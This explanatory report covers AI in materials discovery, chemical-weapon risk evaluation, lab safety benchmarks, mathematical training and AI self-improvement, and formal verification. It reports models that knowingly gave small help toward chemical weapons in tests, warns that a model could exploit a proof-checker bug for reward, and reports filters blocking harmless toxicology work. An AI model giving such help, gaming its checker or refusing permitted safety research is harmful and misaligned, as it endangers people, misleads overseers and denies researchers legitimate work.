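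The A-Lab remains good evidence that robots can make compounds their software has no recipe for, but it is weaker evidence that calculations can identify makeable compounds nobody has seen. Chemists had already reported the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets, so the target list probably contained far more makeable compounds than a random sample of predictions would.

### GNoME and the problem of disorder

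The A-Lab had checked its targets against predictions from GNoME, which Google DeepMind announced at the same time. GNoME produced 2.2 million candidate crystal structures, of which its database lists 384,870 as stable. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, picked ten of the stable structures at random and found that each corresponded to a known structure. If a quarter of the database had no known counterpart, a random sample of ten would include at least one such entry about 94 percent of the time. The sample is small, but it suggests that most entries closely resemble structures chemists already know.

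Disorder was again the main cause. One predicted compound puts terbium and samarium in separate positions, although their ions have the same charge and differ in radius by only about 4 percent. In a real crystal they would almost certainly mix. Separating such atoms makes a crystal less symmetrical, and this effect is visible across the database. The four most common symmetry types all lack a centre of symmetry and account for about a third of the entries, but few known crystals belong to these types. About 11 percent of the entries contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, which few laboratories could handle even if the compounds exist.

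A compound can be new even if its structure is already known. One of the ten entries combined gallium, niobium and osmium in a structure that chemists knew from other metals, and Cheetham and Seshadri were impressed that the method had identified it. They considered the approach promising but found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once.

Later work supports the concern about disorder. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) reports that many GNoME structures have plausible disordered parents in the database of known crystals. Screening for disorder does not always detect it. The developers of MatterGen, a generative model from Microsoft, compared its proposals with disordered structures and had one proposed compound made in a laboratory. According to *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026),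 a later analysis argued that this compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen belonged to a known disordered family.

### A productivity claim that MIT disavowed

In November 2024 a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a paper that seemed to show how much AI speeds up materials research. According to The Decoder, the student claimed that teams using an AI tool at a US company with more than 1,000 researchers discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patents and produced 17 percent more product innovations. Nature and other outlets covered the paper before any journal had accepted it.

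On 16 May 2025 the university announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) includes a statement by the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who were thanked in the disputed paper. They had raised concerns with the university and warned that the paper was already influencing projections about AI and science. MIT did not disclose the findings of its confidential review. The 44 percent figure is not reliable evidence that AI helps materials scientists, though MIT's statement does not show that AI fails to help them.

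### Better software for reading measurements

Fei, McDermott and Ceder, who worked on the A-Lab, have since helped develop Dara, a program that addresses the ambiguity that caused the A-Lab trouble. By default, Dara searches combinations of up to five known substances and reports every combination that fits the measured pattern well. If a chemist claims to have made a single mixed crystal, Dara can test whether a simple mixture of two known compounds fits equally well. It groups structures that differ only slightly in the arrangement of their atoms instead of choosing one. Another measurement or an expert still has to resolve the ambiguity, because Dara isn't meant to determine which atoms occupy which positions.

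Other programs combine a quick guess with a slower test. In *Automated multiphase identification and refinement in powder diffraction using mismatch-tolerant machine learning* (2026), a neural network proposes the substances in a mixture and refinement then tests them. *MatDiffract* (2026) re-ranks its first guesses by how well they fit the whole pattern, and its developers compared it with commercial software on 875 measured patterns. Expert crystallographers inspect the plotted pattern before accepting a result, rather than relying on a single fit number. *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* (2026) describes an agent that imitates this by having a language model look at the plot.

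AutoXRD is closer in design to the search for a formal proof. A language model proposes the next adjustment and predicts its effect, and a conventional program decides whether to accept it. For example, if the instrument's alignment shifts every peak slightly, the model must predict how much a correction will reduce the shift. The program rejects the step if the shift does not shrink enough or if the new fit breaks a physical rule. Unlike Lean's kernel, this program applies thresholds that people chose, and a wrong structure can satisfy all of them.

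Wu and Sun tested ten language models with this system on 134 tasks. The models averaged 57.8 out of 100, and the best, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 81.1. The average was 61.9 on questions about analysis and 53.7 on complete analyses of measured patterns. The models were fairly good at judging whether to accept a finished result, but much weaker at choosing the next adjustment and measuring how much of each substance a sample contained.

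These programs improve how one sample is interpreted, but to replicate the claim, someone has to make the substance again, preferably in another laboratory. *PowderLine* (2026) makes the analysis easier to replicate by recording it in a form that people and AI agents can rerun exactly. A robot's instructions could make the synthesis equally easy to share, but they are usually written for one machine. According to R&D World, the developers of AutoLabs say its design could in theory extend to other liquid-handling robots.

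### How checking compares in the two fields

The table compares a formal proof with a new solid material identified by X-ray diffraction.

| | Proof checked in Lean | Material identified by diffraction |
|---|---|---|
| What a check establishes | The formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms | The proposed structure fits the pattern better than the alternatives someone tried |
| Cost | Computing time, plus expert time to read the statement | In the A-Lab, four hours of heating and an eight-minute scan, plus expert time to compare alternatives |
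| Who can repeat it | Anyone with the code and a suitable computer | Anyone with the data can repeat the analysis, but repeating the synthesis takes a laboratory |
| Errors that survive | A statement that differs from the intended theorem, a wrong definition, an undiscovered bug | Unnoticed disorder or impurities, an overlooked earlier report, a synthesis that nobody else can reproduce |

Formal proof also rests on human judgment, because only people can decide whether the formal statement is the theorem they meant. AI systems in both fields have failed in similar ways, by meeting a definition that did not match what readers understood by the claim. Harmonic's system proved an easier version of Erdős problem 124, and the A-Lab made compounds that were new to its software but not to chemists.

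Once mathematicians agree on a claim, Lean's kernel can check every remaining step without further experiment. Chemists who agree on the question, such as whether a powder contains ordered Mg₃NiO₄, still have to infer the answer from measurements that other structures might also explain. A proof assistant could verify the arithmetic of a refinement, or prove that the sample must be compound A if it is either A or B and the pattern excludes B. But it couldn't establish that A and B were the only possibilities or that the robot had loaded the right powder.

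The contrast with mathematics is smaller in some cases. Most of OpenAI's October manuscripts had no formal proof, so readers had to judge the argument much as a chemist judges a fit. The A-Lab's difficulties are typical of inorganic solids, in which one element can replace another with little change to the structure. Latturner points out that changing a molecular compound's composition usually alters its crystal structure in an obvious way, so the same mistake would be easier to notice.

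A misread measurement can do more damage in an automated laboratory, because software may act on it before a chemist has checked it. The A-Lab kept a database of the reactions it had observed and skipped recipes whose outcomes it could infer from them, which in some cases cut the number of recipes to test by up to 80 percent. If the software misidentifies a powder, it can add a false reaction to the database and then skip a recipe that would have worked. Fei and colleagues suggest that algorithms may handle such errors less well than human experts.

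## Toxic chemicals and laboratory accidents: what AI adds to the danger

Chemistry research can injure people, accidentally or deliberately. Most discussions of deliberate harm start with an experiment that Fabio Urbina and colleagues published in 2022. They used a generative model from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, that proposed molecules for new drugs. The model's scoring normally rewarded molecules likely to act on a chosen target in the body and penalized those likely to be poisonous. For a Swiss conference on new technologies and weapons control, the team made it favour toxicity instead. In under six hours, the model proposed about 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. These molecules, none of which the team made, included known chemical warfare agents that were absent from the training data and new molecules that the software predicted to be even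 more toxic.

The experiment showed that software for designing medicines needs little change to search for poisons, because it already has to predict toxicity to avoid it. The appearance of real agents on the list suggests that the predictions had some value. But the toxicity of the new molecules was only predicted, not measured, and nobody knows how many would be that poisonous or stable enough to test. The experiment did not address how to make, store or release any of them. An attacker also doesn't need a new poison, since governments made and used chemical weapons long before computers existed.

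*HybridMolGen*, which describes a newer design program, acknowledges that the same method could generate toxic compounds or designer drugs. Its developers filter the output for predicted toxicity and plan to release the trained model with safety constraints, partly so that less wealthy institutions can use it. Wide access would also leave the developers with less control over what people do with the model.

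### The barriers between an idea and harm

Someone who wants to hurt people with a chemical has to choose an agent, find a synthesis that works, obtain materials and equipment, produce enough without dying or attracting attention, and deliver it to the victims. Failing at any step is enough to stop the attempt.

AI lowers these barriers unevenly. It helps most with choosing an agent, which was never the hardest part. It can also propose a synthesis, though the route may not work. It cannot supply the physical materials. Suppliers' screening of customers and controls under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, apply when someone tries to obtain materials. A model can give advice about production and delivery, but both depend on equipment and practice.

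That advice may matter more than brilliant design. Suppose someone has an independent 50 percent chance of clearing each of the five barriers. Their chance of clearing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. If AI guaranteed success in choosing the agent, that chance would double to about 6 percent. If AI instead raised the chance at every barrier to 70 percent, the chance of clearing all five would be about 17 percent. These numbers are invented, and real barriers are neither equal nor independent, but moderate help throughout a project can add more danger than perfect help with one part. If one barrier stays almost impassable, though, help with the others changes little.

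### The CB-1 and CB-2 levels

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two levels of this risk, each covering chemical and biological weapons together. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and deploy it with potentially catastrophic results. It has CB-2 capabilities if a well-resourced team developing new weapons could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

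Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that a model has passed the CB-1 threshold, so it assumes that its more capable models have and applies the matching safeguards. These include classifiers, which are programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones. Anthropic withheld the CB-2 label because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of that model's weaknesses. Mythos 5.1 had few original ideas, judged strategy poorly and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

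The CB-2 threshold may be close. In June, Anthropic described the judgement as "much less clear" for the earlier Mythos 5 than for previous models, in a system card that survives in a copy titled *Claude Fable 5*. The company thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an update to the threshold for new weapons, so the June and September judgements may not be strictly comparable.

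### How much of the evidence is chemical

A model can reach either level on its biology alone, so its level is weak evidence of its ability in chemistry. There is also little chemical evidence behind the levels. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked experts to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its uplift from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means no help beyond textbooks or a simple web search, 3 means help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 means rare insights that a world-leading expert could offer. Two of the three chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0. The biology experts' median was 2.

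Three people who disagree this much can't establish how dangerous the model is. The experts may have asked for different things, or one may have known more to begin with and so gained less. The automated tests in that part of the card can't settle the matter because they all concern viruses, DNA or RNA, so the chemistry assessment depends entirely on evaluations run by people. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique, draws attention to Anthropic's dependence on such evaluations.

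The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes some chemistry results separately. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares models with people who have doctorates or equivalent experience. These experts averaged 48 percent on AISI's chemistry questions and 38 percent on its biology questions. A model first beat the biology experts in 2024, and by the report's publication models had far surpassed them, with chemistry "fast catching up". Elsewhere AISI combines the two fields and says that models outperform experts at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work, where the best systems are up to 90 percent better. A reader who saw only these combined results could easily assume that models had an equally large lead in chemistry.

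AISI's most striking results with novices are in biology. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. A virus copies itself once it is in the right cells, but a chemist has to make every gram of a chemical. The ability to write a protocol for recreating a virus is therefore weak evidence that someone could produce a useful quantity of a toxic chemical.

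A model's willingness to help with chemical weapons is also different from its ability to do so. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) covers a February report in which Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, when operating a computer in certain tests, knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways". The finding is specific to chemistry, but it concerns a failure to refuse, and such small support may not give anyone an ability they lacked.

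Evidence of real attempts is scarcer still. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) sorts the misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 into seven areas, which include biological misuse and conventional weapons but not chemical weapons. This is mildly reassuring, since a company looking for such cases would probably have given several of them their own heading. But the report covers only what one company detected on its own products, and governments with weapons programmes may use other models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive chemical and biological programmes, and argues that access to frontier models could speed these up. A state already has chemists, materials and production sites, so AI would help it differently from how it would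 help a lone novice.

Safeguards can also fail for ordinary reasons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, in which classifiers against biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations. The gap shows that a developer's description of its safeguards may not match what is running everywhere the model can be accessed, though it does not show that any contractor sought a weapon.

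### Whether skill and materials still protect people

Many people who doubt that AI adds much danger argue that information was never the main obstacle. Laboratory work depends on tacit skill, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words, such as noticing that a mixture looks wrong or that a reaction is warming too quickly. Someone with perfect instructions can still fail without that skill, and even a skilled person will fail without the materials.

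History partly supports this argument. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained chemists and its own plant, but it still had trouble with production and delivery. These problems probably reduced the number of deaths, but its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway still killed more than a dozen people. The case also shows that an attack can be terrible without approaching the catastrophic scale that the CB levels are meant to address.

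The best-known randomized trial of uplift, by Hong and colleagues, was in biology and used models from mid-2025. Novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus, some with AI models and some with only the internet. The trial found no significant difference between the groups in how many people completed the whole sequence. That is consistent with the argument about tacit skill, but so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a moderate effect. AISI, quoted in Transformer, concluded that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model's help. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent randomized trial in chemistry, or one in biology using 2026 models.

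Mythos 5.1's mistakes are a more direct reason to think that expertise still matters. Its testers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and yields and doses that were guesses. The model dismissed practical obstacles until someone challenged it, and then readily revised the plan. People who knew how to challenge its advice usually caught the errors, while others carried them forward. However, these faults are unlikely to remain a barrier to misuse, because they also make a model worse for honest chemists and developers are trying to fix them.

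The main reply to the argument about skill is that robots can handle the chemicals. At a conference in London in October 2026, the US defence official Cassandra Simmons-Brown said that a combination of technologies including advanced AI and automated chemistry was "rapidly lowering traditional barriers" to acquiring and using chemical weapons. The UK Ministry of Defence's *International experts convene in London to tackle evolving chemical weapons threats* includes her remarks but no supporting data. Her position gives her access to intelligence that outsiders lack, but her claim is hard for them to assess without published evidence.

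Today's automated laboratories only partly support the reply. They take over measuring, mixing and repetition, but Molecule.one still needed chemists to diagnose a failed round, and AutoLabs did worse with non-experts' help than without it. Much of the skill has therefore moved from the person doing the experiment by hand to the people who run the machines. These laboratories also work in tiny volumes, which suit the search for a reaction, but a weapon requires production in quantity.

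This gives the staff of an automated laboratory a chance to notice and refuse a suspicious request. The protection is weaker if anyone can build such a laboratory. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) describes RoboChem-Flex, a cheap modular system that can optimize reactions with or without a person in the loop. It improves reactions that someone has already chosen, and its owner still needs the starting materials. If such systems spread and become easier to run, the need for tacit skill will protect people less, and safety will have to depend more on controlling materials.

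### Accidents without ill intent

An AI-planned experiment can hurt someone even if everyone involved means well. Chemistry is already dangerous without AI. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites US records of accidental chemical releases that led to 57 deaths and 227 serious injuries between April 2020 and July 2024. Those figures include releases outside laboratories and do not measure any effect of AI.

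A plan that is safe at one scale can be dangerous at another. A reaction that gives off heat stays cool as long as the heat can escape through the surface of the liquid and its container. If a chemist repeats a ten-microlitre reaction in ten litres, the volume grows a million times. For a container of the same shape, the surface grows only 10,000 times, so each square centimetre has to carry away 100 times as much heat. If it can't, the mixture warms up, reacts faster and gives off heat faster still. A robot may therefore run thousands of small trials safely, but the best one may still be dangerous to scale up. A model that gets a quantity wrong by a factor of ten, as Mythos 5.1 sometimes did, could cause an accident in the same way.

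To test whether models recognize such dangers, Zhou and colleagues gave 19 models 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 written scenarios from laboratory work. In each scenario, a model had to list the hazards and predict the consequences of particular actions. GPT-4o did best on the text-only multiple-choice questions, with 86.55 percent. DeepSeek-R1 had the best average score for predicting consequences, at 85.85 percent. No model reached 70 percent for identifying hazards, and models did worse in chemistry than in biology or physics.

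On average, models scored about 70 percent on common hazards but only 53 percent on the dangers of improper operation. These low scores are more relevant to an automated laboratory than the high scores on multiple choice, because a multiple-choice question lists what to consider, while a chemist who asks for a procedure may never mention the hazard.

Long answers also inflated some of the scores. The small model GPT-4o-mini came first at identifying hazards, with 67.85 percent, partly because it listed so many. When every model had to list the same number of hazards, GPT-4o and o3-mini both beat it. A longer list is more likely to include the real danger, but a person in a hurry may miss it. Zhou and colleagues found that the most common fault was poor prioritization, with models stressing one dramatic hazard and neglecting others. In another case, GPT-4o had to pick the pair of chemicals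 whose combined toxicity is greater than the sum of their separate effects. It chose two that harm the body in similar ways, but whose effects only add up.

All of these models are now old, and their successors would probably score higher. *LABSHIELD*, a benchmark from March 2026, nonetheless found a similar gap between recognizing an answer and acting on it. Its 164 tasks show models a laboratory from several camera angles and follow US workplace safety standards and the international system for labelling hazardous chemicals. Models scored an average of 32.0 percent lower on more open-ended safety tasks in professional laboratories than on general multiple-choice questions. Neither benchmark measures how often laboratories that use AI have accidents, and a careful chemist or a well-designed machine may stop a bad plan before it causes one.

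But people do not always check. In a survey of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame, more than 10 percent regularly used language models to design experiments, and more than 30 percent had at least moderate trust in the models' suggestions. Zhou and colleagues worry that fluent answers create an "illusion of understanding", persuading researchers that they know more than they do.

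Robots also add dangers. *PREVENT* (2025), which concerns mobile robots in chemistry laboratories, explains that common navigation sensors do not detect small hazards such as a spill, a dropped vial or a contaminated glove. A robot may drive through a spill and continue with its task. Its lithium-ion battery can also explode in a fire. A person in the room would probably notice the spill but would also breathe the vapour, so moving people out prevents that exposure but makes spills harder to spot.

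There seems to be no well-documented public case of an injury from an AI-planned experiment. This is weak evidence of safety, because few laboratories let AI plan experiments until recently and minor accidents often go unreported. The known failures, such as Molecule.one's incompatible ingredients and the errors in AutoLabs' instructions, are milder, but the same kinds of mistake could injure someone in a hotter or more toxic reaction.

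*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that language models reduce the amount of software someone has to write for each laboratory task but raise the standard of reliability the laboratory needs. One remedy is to put a stricter program between the model and the robot. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a system called VERID that first runs each plan in a digital twin, a software copy of the laboratory. The simulation stops plans that would overfill a container, make the robot's arm hit something or combine chemicals that react dangerously. After the robot has carried out a plan, scientists can compare its code with video of what it did.

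For chemical combinations, such a check can use a table of incompatible substances. If the table lists strong oxidizers as incompatible with flammable solvents, the program rejects any plan that mixes them, regardless of the justification the model generates. But the table contains only the dangers that people have entered, and it can't detect a mislabeled bottle. It is also most likely to be incomplete for reactions nobody has tried before, which these laboratories exist to find.

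Such accidents satisfy the route condition for a distinct question, since the harm depends on how substances react with each other. The CB levels do not measure the risk of them, because a model that is useless to a weapon-maker could still give a student a dangerous procedure.

### Detection, antidotes and safer substitutes

The same tools can protect people from toxic chemicals. Speakers at the London conference discussed applying machine learning to chemical analysis, identifying unknown chemicals in complex samples and tracing a chemical to its source. Early-career scientists presented work on portable screening and on signs of exposure in the body. Faster identification helps doctors choose a treatment and helps rescuers judge when an area is safe to enter. Tracing the source may also deter attackers who would otherwise expect to escape blame.

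AI may improve detection of toxic chemicals sooner than it improves treatment. A program that identifies a chemical can be useful once someone has tested it on known samples. A model might propose an antidote in an afternoon, but the drug would still need years of synthesis, safety testing and manufacture. Urbina's experiment illustrates the imbalance between poisons and antidotes, because a poison only has to do harm, whereas an antidote has to work quickly in an injured person without adding to the injury.

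Safer substitutes could prevent more everyday harm than either, since workers handle toxic solvents and other industrial chemicals constantly. A design program can look for them by trading performance against toxicity:

score = performance − ½ × predicted toxicity

If a program scores solvents by subtracting half their predicted toxicity from their performance, a solvent with 90 for performance and 60 for toxicity gets a total of 60. Another with 80 and 10 gets 75, so it ranks higher. The program could still give a high score to a dangerous solvent if the toxicity model has not learned to predict the harm it causes. Manufacturers have previously replaced a plastics ingredient with a closely related chemical that turned out to have similar effects on hormones.

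This protective work needs the knowledge of toxicity that developers are most cautious about sharing. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it blocked nearly all biology questions. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August the company cut those blocks by about 85 percent because they stopped too much harmless work, but continued to bar areas such as virology and toxicology. A chemist checking whether a new solvent is safe may therefore be refused just as someone looking for a poison would be. To address this, Anthropic gives vetted life-science researchers access to the Mythos models with fewer restrictions. That suits an established toxicology institute better than a small manufacturer that wants to replace one hazardous ingredient.

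## How mathematical ability feeds back into AI systems and software safety

Developers train models on mathematical problems, and models that are good at mathematics can find cheaper ways to train and run other models. They may also make software safer by proving that a program does what its designers specified.

### Why developers train on mathematics

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt a model makes, and a training run can involve more than a million attempts. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that mathematics suits this because its problems are well posed and the answer is often a single number or expression. A program can compare that answer with the known one almost instantly, whereas scoring a million business plans would take a large staff. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader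 Reasoning?* (2025) adds that mathematics is one of the few fields where developers can generate and verify long chains of reasoning in large numbers.

The experiments of Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, give an idea of the scale. In one training step, the model receives 512 problems and writes 16 answers to each, or 8,192 in total. A right answer typically earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The training method then compares each answer with the whole group of 16 for the same problem:

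advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the model has no difference to learn from, so developers need problems that it solves only some of the time. Cheng and colleagues generated about 1.6 million answers over 200 training steps.

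A checker that tests only the final answer also rewards bad reasoning when the answer happens to be correct. A proof assistant avoids this by checking every step. But someone has to formalize each problem first, and the model may exploit a bug in the proof assistant instead of finding a valid proof.

### Whether the gains carry over to other tasks

If training on mathematics also improved a model's planning or programming, harmless problems could strengthen abilities that are dangerous if misused. The evidence so far is mixed on whether mathematical training improves these skills.

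Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other fields. They then trained the model Qwen3-14B-Base in two ways on the same mathematical problems. One version learned to imitate a stronger model's written solutions, while the other used reinforcement learning, with only the correct answers as a guide.

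| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Tasks that need little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 29.7 | 45.7 |
| Imitation | 49.8 | 21.9 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 40.6 | 53.2 |

The scores are percentages. Those for mathematics and for tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, are averages over four tests, while the programming score comes from a single test. Both methods greatly improved the model's mathematics, but imitation made it worse at the other tasks. One likely reason is that imitation trains a model to copy someone else's way of writing, whereas reinforcement learning selects among answers the model already produces. Consistent with this, Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's word probabilities less than imitation did.

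Cheng and colleagues later used reinforcement learning to train two models from different families on 48,000 mathematical problems, and their results show that this method doesn't reliably prevent such losses. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to one model's training improved its programming but did not improve its performance on every task.

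Training can also make a model more reliable while reducing the range of problems it can solve at all. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in N independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a model solves one problem 50 percent of the time and another 1 percent of the time, and training changes these rates to 90 percent and zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 25.5 to 45 percent. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one could solve only the first.

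Cheng and colleagues most often found this pattern, especially in mathematics. But on a reasoning task called BoxNet, which the original model rarely solved, training raised the success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 percent on a single attempt and from 34 to 51 percent within 1,024 attempts. Success over many attempts matters for research because an open problem needs only one correct proof, which a proof assistant can identify among a thousand failures. A developer looking for new theorems may therefore prefer a less reliable model that tries more approaches.

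The same team compared the methods one model used on 240 questions before and after training, and found that the average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13 percent of the trained model's answers used a method that had not appeared in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. The original model might have used those methods if it had given more answers, so this does not show that training taught the model new ones. Cheng and colleagues argue that much of the effect comes from changing how often a model chooses each method. That helps on other tasks where the favoured methods work, but harms performance on tasks that need a method training has made rare.

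*Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) supports this view with experiments within mathematics. One method it studied is the pigeonhole principle, which is used in both number theory and geometry and implies, for example, that at least two of any 13 people have birthdays in the same month. To improve a model at geometry problems that use this principle, one could train it on number theory problems that also use it, or on geometry problems that use another method. Training on problems that shared the method helped more than training on problems that shared the topic in all 40 comparisons, which covered five models and several other combinations of method and topic.

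Developers therefore can't assume that mathematical training will improve a model's other abilities or leave them unchanged, so they have to test each model. The models that Huan's and Cheng's teams trained were fairly small, with 12 to 14 billion parameters. The largest developers train their models on many subjects at once, so outsiders can't tell how much of a leading model's skill in programming, for example, comes from training on mathematics.

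### Algorithms that make AI cheaper

A model can also affect AI development through what it discovers. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better algorithms by repeatedly modifying programs. Its language models propose changes to earlier programs, and an automatic evaluator runs and scores the results. A database stores the programs and selects which ones the models work from next. The method works only for problems whose solutions a program can score.

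Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that its system found a method for assigning work to Google's computers that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources. The system also sped up a routine used in training Google's Gemini models by 23 percent, which cut their total training time by 1 percent. These figures imply that the routine took up about 5 percent of training time, which is roughly the most that any speedup of it could have saved. It also reduced the time engineers spent on such routines from weeks to days, which may matter more because they can try more ideas.

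These savings are modest, but AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it had helped to speed up the training of its own successors. Some later results are larger. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the company now regularly uses the system to design its AI chips and has built one of the system's proposed circuits into the next generation. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and the software company Schrödinger made machine-learned force fields, which predict molecular energies, about four times as fast to train and run. All of these figures come from Google and its customers. Klarna's result also doesn't mean that Google could double Gemini's training speed, since Google's engineers had probably already made the easiest improvements.

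Meta is doing similar work with KernelEvolve, in which several language models write low-level code for different AI chips, tools test it, and the system saves good examples for later use (Import AI, 2026). These routines are called kernels, but they are unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. In July 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) announced that any Google Cloud customer could use AlphaEvolve.

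The OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture has also found a way to train a small language model in fewer steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes its entry for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train such a model in as few steps as possible. The OpenAI model found a better schedule for shrinking the adjustments made at each step as training proceeds. Six successive record entries, which went from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cited this work. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which built on the OpenAI model's discovery. Testing such an idea on a small model takes little compute, but a method that works there may not help with a much larger one.

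### Theorems that make nothing cheaper

Most results in pure mathematics do not make computers faster. One example is AlphaEvolve's work on the kissing number problem, which asks how many balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions the answer is six. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 in 11 dimensions. It worked on more than 50 open mathematical problems and improved the best known solution for about a fifth of them, including this one.

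Some theorems show that a calculation cannot be done with less than a certain amount of computation. One result OpenAI published in August concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc. The theorem gives a minimum size, of order n⁴/log n, for certain formulas that calculate the permanent of an n × n table. This rules out much smaller formulas of this kind, but it doesn't provide a faster way to calculate the permanent.

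Matrix multiplication is a less obvious case. Matrices are rectangular tables of numbers, and multiplying them takes up much of the computing time of AI models. The usual method for two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, a method from 1969 takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 for complex numbers. Applying the method repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices increases the saving. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, which take five levels, the new method uses (48/49)⁵, or about 90 percent, as many multiplications as the 1969 method. But computers also spend time adding numbers and moving data, so the new method may not save any time. Google's 1 percent saving in training time came instead from a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller ones for its chips.

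The number of new theorems is therefore a poor measure of how quickly AI is improving itself. The abilities used to prove them may still be useful for improving AI, as the OpenAI model's success in both areas suggests.

### Proofs that software works

Google had to verify that AlphaEvolve's redesigned arithmetic circuit still gave correct results before using it. Testing every case is often impossible. Two 32-bit numbers can form 2⁶⁴ pairs, for example, but a proof can cover all of them at once.

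Formal verification means proving that a program meets a specification, a precise statement of what it should do. A program that sorts a list, for example, should return the same items in ascending order. If the program changes the list only by swapping items, it can't add or lose any. If each pass moves the largest remaining item to the end of the unsorted part, the list must eventually be in order. A proof assistant can check both arguments for lists of every length.

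The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core that controls what other programs on a computer can do. In 2009 its developers announced a machine-checked proof that about 8,700 lines of code met their specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 for every line of code, and took roughly 20 person-years, including work on the tools. Few companies could justify that much work for ordinary software.

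AI models that write formal proofs could make software verification much cheaper without requiring users to trust the model. This is probably the clearest way in which mathematical ability could improve safety. Proofs about software tend to be long and tedious rather than deep, which makes them suitable for automation. Encryption libraries are good candidates for verification because they are fairly small and their specifications are unusually precise. The software that limits what AI agents can access is also a good candidate.

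### Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want similar guarantees for AI systems. In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that people should require proofs that powerful AI systems meet human specifications. An AI system could write a program and a proof that the program is safe, and a checker would block the program if the proof failed. The checker could be simple even if finding the proof took great intelligence.

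Guaranteed safe AI, proposed in 2024 by David Dalrymple and colleagues, has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system will meet the specification if the world model is right, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

Consider a laboratory robot whose arm moves at up to 1 metre per second and takes 0.2 seconds to stop after its sensor detects someone nearby. The specification is that the moving arm must never touch a person. If people stand still, it is easy to prove that the arm meets this specification by beginning to stop whenever someone is within half a metre, because it can travel only 0.2 metres further. But if someone walks towards the arm at 2 metres per second, the gap closes by (1 + 2) × 0.2 = 0.6 metres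 before the arm stops, and it can hit them. The proof's arithmetic is correct, but its world model leaves out people's movement.
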